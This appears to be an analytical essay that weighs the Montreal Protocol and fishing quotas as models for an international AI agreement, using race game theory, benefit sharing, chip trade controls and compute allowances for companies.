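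Negotiators of an AI agreement would also have to decide which state's share a training run counts against, much as the Indian Ocean states argued over catches by foreign vessels. A Chinese company can rent chips that an American company operates in Malaysia, so all three states could have a claim or liability.

Even a perfect count of computing would not measure how much risk each state creates. A tonne of mackerel reduces the stock by the same amount whoever catches it, but a state with 40 percent of the computing could create 5 percent of the risk of catastrophe or 95 percent. Suppose two developers each use 40 units to train similar models. One tests its model carefully and creates a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe, while the other skips the tests and creates a 2 percent chance, which is 20 times the risk. A thief with a copy of a model could also be dangerous with almost no computing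 of their own. According to Barnett, a model that takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a cluster of only a few.

Shares also make sense only if each developer adds to the total risk, which may not be the case. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies whose shared risk depends only on how far the more capable company is ahead of safety research, so the other company adds no risk until it takes the lead. If this is roughly right, limiting the size of the largest training run would do more good than dividing a total.

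Defenders of compute shares can reply that governments have to count something, and that a state with few chips cannot train the largest models. This justifies using shares to limit what a state could build, as long as nobody treats them as shares of a risk budget. Governments would still need separate rules for careful testing.

### How restraint can tempt a rival

Under catch quotas, a fleet that holds back leaves more fish for others, but a leading AI developer that holds back could lose the whole race to a rival. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which a developer can improve its chance of finishing first by spending less on safety, which encourages its competitors to do the same.

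*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. Pausing here means prioritizing safety, so a state that pauses can still win, but more slowly. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe for both.

Their formulas show what happens when one state has a clear lead. With a capability gap of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.1 in the model's units, the laggard has a 12 percent chance of winning if both states race. If the leader pauses and the laggard races, this rises to 38 percent. Suppose a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth nothing and a catastrophe costs 2. The laggard's expected payoff from racing alone is then:

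0.38 × (0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 2) = 0.21

If the laggard also pauses, its expected payoff is only 0.12, so it races. The leader still does better by pausing (0.51) than by racing (0.45), because it fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion". If the laggard expects a catastrophe to bring a loss of 4 instead of 2, its payoff from racing alone falls to 0.09, and it pauses too.

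The result therefore depends on how bad governments think a catastrophe would be, and Roussel and colleagues argue that this concern is growing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) goes further, arguing that racing is so dangerous, even for the winner, that cooperation is the better choice. In its payoff table, each state gets 5 if neither races, and a state that races alone gets 3. Neither state would then be tempted to cheat, but these payoffs are based on a judgement about the danger rather than a measurement of it.

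In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies watch each other and can change speed at any time. They always race when the danger is low and hold back to the pace of safety research when it is high. In between, either outcome is stable. With one set of illustrative values, and safety research advancing at half the top speed of AI development, racing is the only stable outcome if the rate of disaster is below 0.5 per period, and it stops being stable above 1. If safety research advances at 90 percent of top speed, these cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. The length of a period is arbitrary, so the direction of the change matters more than the numbers. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain because a company then gains less by racing.

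Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company that can hide a new model for a while can build a lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at middling levels of danger, restraint survives only if the rival's delay in responding is short enough. They model companies that maximise profit, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests comparing agreements by how much the first state to defect improves its chance of winning. In the example from Roussel and colleagues, the laggard gains 26 percentage points. The leader could reduce this gain by detecting the breach early and resuming the race. Scientists took about five years to detect the new CFC-11 emissions, which would be far too long in a race where a few months may decide the winner.

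In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. Individuals playing a simple game are a poor guide to what governments will do. Still, the finding is a reason to worry about equal cuts, because they leave the state in second place still behind.

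### Later deadlines and money for latecomers

The Protocol could give developing countries ten more years to comply because they used few CFCs at the time, and money could cover most of the cost of changing their factories. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) reports that contributions to the Multilateral Fund had reached $5 billion by November 2023. It credits the funding and the flexible schedules with attracting countries that had at first opposed the treaty.

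Later deadlines are the device least suited to AI. The most important latecomer is China, whose models Finke puts about seven months behind American ones. A ten-year delay would let China take the lead, and even a one-year delay might. Most other countries have no frontier developer, so they have nothing to postpone.

Money is more promising, although no fund could fully compensate a great power for giving up a chance at military or economic dominance. A treaty could instead give the loser of the race a share of the benefits. If the loser in the model of Roussel and colleagues gets half the value of a safe win instead of nothing, the laggard's expected payoff is 0.52 from racing alone and 0.56 from pausing. Sharing the benefits is therefore enough to stop the laggard racing, even with no greater fear of a catastrophe.

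The promise to share is the weak point, because a state that had won such a race might be too powerful for anyone to hold to it. Benefits that states receive from the start, such as chips or access to existing models, are easier to rely on. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, as Hatz describes it, would have members regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and jointly restrict the supply of key inputs to countries that stay out. Critics say such clubs may deepen the divide between technologically advanced states and the rest.

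States could also share safety methods, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests. The paper compares this to the United States sharing information on permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Safety methods are easy to copy, and a state has good reason to want its rival's AI to stay under control. But better safety methods could lead a developer to deploy powerful systems sooner.

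### Changing the limit by majority vote

Parties to the Protocol can tighten its limits without new ratifications, and their experts regularly tell them what industry can achieve. The political scientists Charles Sabel and David Victor, whose work the International Science Council summarises, attribute much of the treaty's success to this kind of monitoring and learning. They concede that a group of chemicals is an easier target than the full range of greenhouse gas emitters.

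An AI limit would need adjusting more often than the limits on CFCs. If the parties meet once a year and a change takes effect six months after the official notice, they may need 18 months to respond to a new algorithm. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 2.7-fold a year, then after 18 months a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would permit models as capable as those that used to need 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

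The United States and China are also each unlikely to let other countries outvote them. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) warns that bodies relying on consensus can end in gridlock, citing the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which states coordinate export controls on arms and related technology. It suggests that leading AI states could have permanent seats or extra decision-making power. But a veto would favour whichever side wanted a looser limit, because a limit left unchanged becomes looser as algorithms improve.

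A better rule might lower the ceiling automatically by, say, 60 percent a year unless both major powers agreed to stop it. In 1987, negotiators similarly made the 50 percent cut take effect unless a large majority voted against it. States would still argue over the percentage, since the estimates range from below 2-fold to far above 10-fold, but they would have to settle it only once.

The parties might also later want to loosen the limit because AI had become safer. Finke's paper is about how they would decide whether to do so. Finke assumes an agreement between the NATO countries and China that limits training compute, with some weaker states still outside it. Finke looked at eight agreements on arms and the environment and found that none set out conditions for ending the whole treaty because it had achieved its purpose.

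Each possible condition for relaxing an AI limit has a weakness:

- A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it has little to do with whether AI is safe by then, and developers could spend the last months preparing to race.
- A council of experts could judge the risk more accurately. Governments might disagree with it, however, about which dangers matter or how much caution they call for.
- A period without AI accidents would prove little about what would happen without the limit, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause accidents on purpose.

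Finke recommends a five-year agreement that creates an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties can't accept the conditions after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A party could also leave at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as an outsider buying enough chips to catch up. Finke chose four months because that is how long the fastest frontier data centre took to build. A party to the Montreal Protocol must wait at least four years before giving a year's notice of withdrawal.

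An easy exit makes an agreement easier to join but weakens it in a crisis. The five-year term has a similar problem, since a state that wants to race can reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the agreement to end. Continuing the limit until the parties agreed on how to relax it would be safer, but fewer governments might sign.

### Trade measures against outsiders

Those who see the Montreal Protocol as a model often point to the threat of trade restrictions against countries that stayed out. The Stimson Center calls this threat a significant incentive and uses the Protocol as an example for rules on cyberspace. Chips for Peace would apply the idea to AI, as would the earlier proposals to deny chips to countries without approved rules.

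Trade bans worked best against countries that depended on trade with members. Most countries depend on others for AI chips because the supply is so concentrated. A country outside an AI treaty could therefore lose access to new chips, which would make it a poor refuge for developers trying to escape the limits.

The threat is much weaker against the state whose membership matters most. If the United States proposed a treaty and China stayed out, the members could do little more than extend the controls China already faces, and China designs and makes its own AI chips. If the United States stayed out, the other members would have to carry out the threat against the world's leading AI power. South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands are essential to the chip industry, but they depend on the United States for their security.

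The existing chip controls cause a further difficulty, because a penalty persuades a state to join only if joining ends it. Suppose a state already loses 10 a year from the controls, would lose another 3 by staying outside the treaty, and would give up 8 by accepting the treaty's limits. If the controls continue whether or not the state joins, joining avoids a loss of only 3, so the state stays out. If joining ends all the restrictions, the state avoids a loss of 13, so it joins.

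The United States would therefore have to offer to sell China the chips it now withholds. This would be a real concession, because it adopted the export controls partly to preserve its lead. The best argument for making it is that, under a treaty, the chips would go into data centres that inspectors could monitor. They would then be less of a threat than chips that China makes for itself and hides, but only if the inspections work.

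Trade measures also control chips much better than they control AI models. Customs officers could at least look for CFCs inside an imported refrigerator. A trained model is made up of numbers called weights, which Barnett puts at about one terabyte for the leading open models. A connection of one gigabit a second could carry that across a border in little more than two hours. Members could stop their companies from buying an outsider's AI services, but once an outsider had published a model's weights, anyone with a few suitable chips could run it.

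Chip restrictions are thus a good way of keeping most countries from becoming havens for developers, and a poor way of forcing a rival power to join. They may also get weaker with time. Barnett thinks it would be very hard to reverse a wide spread of AI chips or of chipmaking, and argues for tracking chips now. (He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the most advanced development, but governments that only wanted to slow it down would need much the same tracking.)

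### Allowances for companies

The American system of CFC allowances relied on having only a few producers to supervise. There are also few frontier AI developers, and governments can meter large data centres. Each government could run its own allowance system, so allowances would need less international agreement than any of the other devices.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), one of two recent proposals that show how such a system could work, would give companies free annual allowances of electrical power for AI, for example ten allowances of one megawatt each, which they could save or sell. It covers only the use of finished models, on the grounds that a limit on all computing would be harsh and unrealistic. This may suit its aim of saving energy, but it leaves out the training of new models, which most of the draft treaties try to control.

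*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) discusses "Plan A", a scenario by Thomas Larsen and colleagues in which countries agree to cap their production of computing and robots. Companies would bid for permits and could trade them, and the state would pay the revenue to its citizens. Because companies would have to buy the permits before they built anything, the permits would be harder to evade than a later tax. An auction would also avoid giving the largest companies a windfall, which the American CFC allowances did at first.

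Trading allowances is riskier for AI than it was for CFCs. Which company produced a given tonne of CFCs made no difference to the ozone layer. But if five AI companies had allowances of 10 units each and one bought the other four allowances, it could train a model with 50 units. That model would be far larger than any of the five could have trained before, although the total would not have changed. Governments would therefore need to limit each training run as well as the total.

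Spreading the allowances widely could lead developers to put more emphasis on speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which this happens when the same resources are divided among more developers. A government might therefore prefer a few well-supervised companies to many small ones, although this would somewhat reduce competition.

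Of these devices, company allowances need the least change for AI, but they only divide a national limit. They don't give the United States or China a reason to accept one.

### Whether AI moves too fast for the comparison

The strongest general objection to the Montreal analogy is that AI develops much faster than ozone depletion did. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, say that AI capabilities often emerge sooner than experts expect, so safety measures fall behind. Finke describes ozone depletion as slow and roughly linear, and AI development as fast and exponential.

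Nearly nine years passed between the Vienna Convention of March 1985 and January 1994, when the Montreal Protocol's current schedule first limited CFC consumption to below 1986 levels. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling 2.7-fold a year, it would fall about 6,000-fold in that time.

Finke would still follow the Vienna Convention in leaving the hardest decisions until governments knew more, but would reverse the order. In the 1980s governments agreed on research first and limits later, whereas Finke's agreement would start with limits and leave until later the question of when to relax them. This would address the delay after signature but would not shorten the negotiations before it, and governments would have to accept costly limits while experts still disagreed about the danger.

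Hatz defends such comparisons even where the cases differ greatly. Many of the works in Hatz's review used nuclear history to describe a strategic problem more precisely, to show what would probably fail or to make it possible to discuss ambitious proposals. None of these uses requires AI to resemble nuclear weapons closely, and the same could be true of comparisons with CFCs and fish. The mackerel dispute is useful to AI negotiators mainly as a warning that states can agree on a total catch and still take more than it allows.
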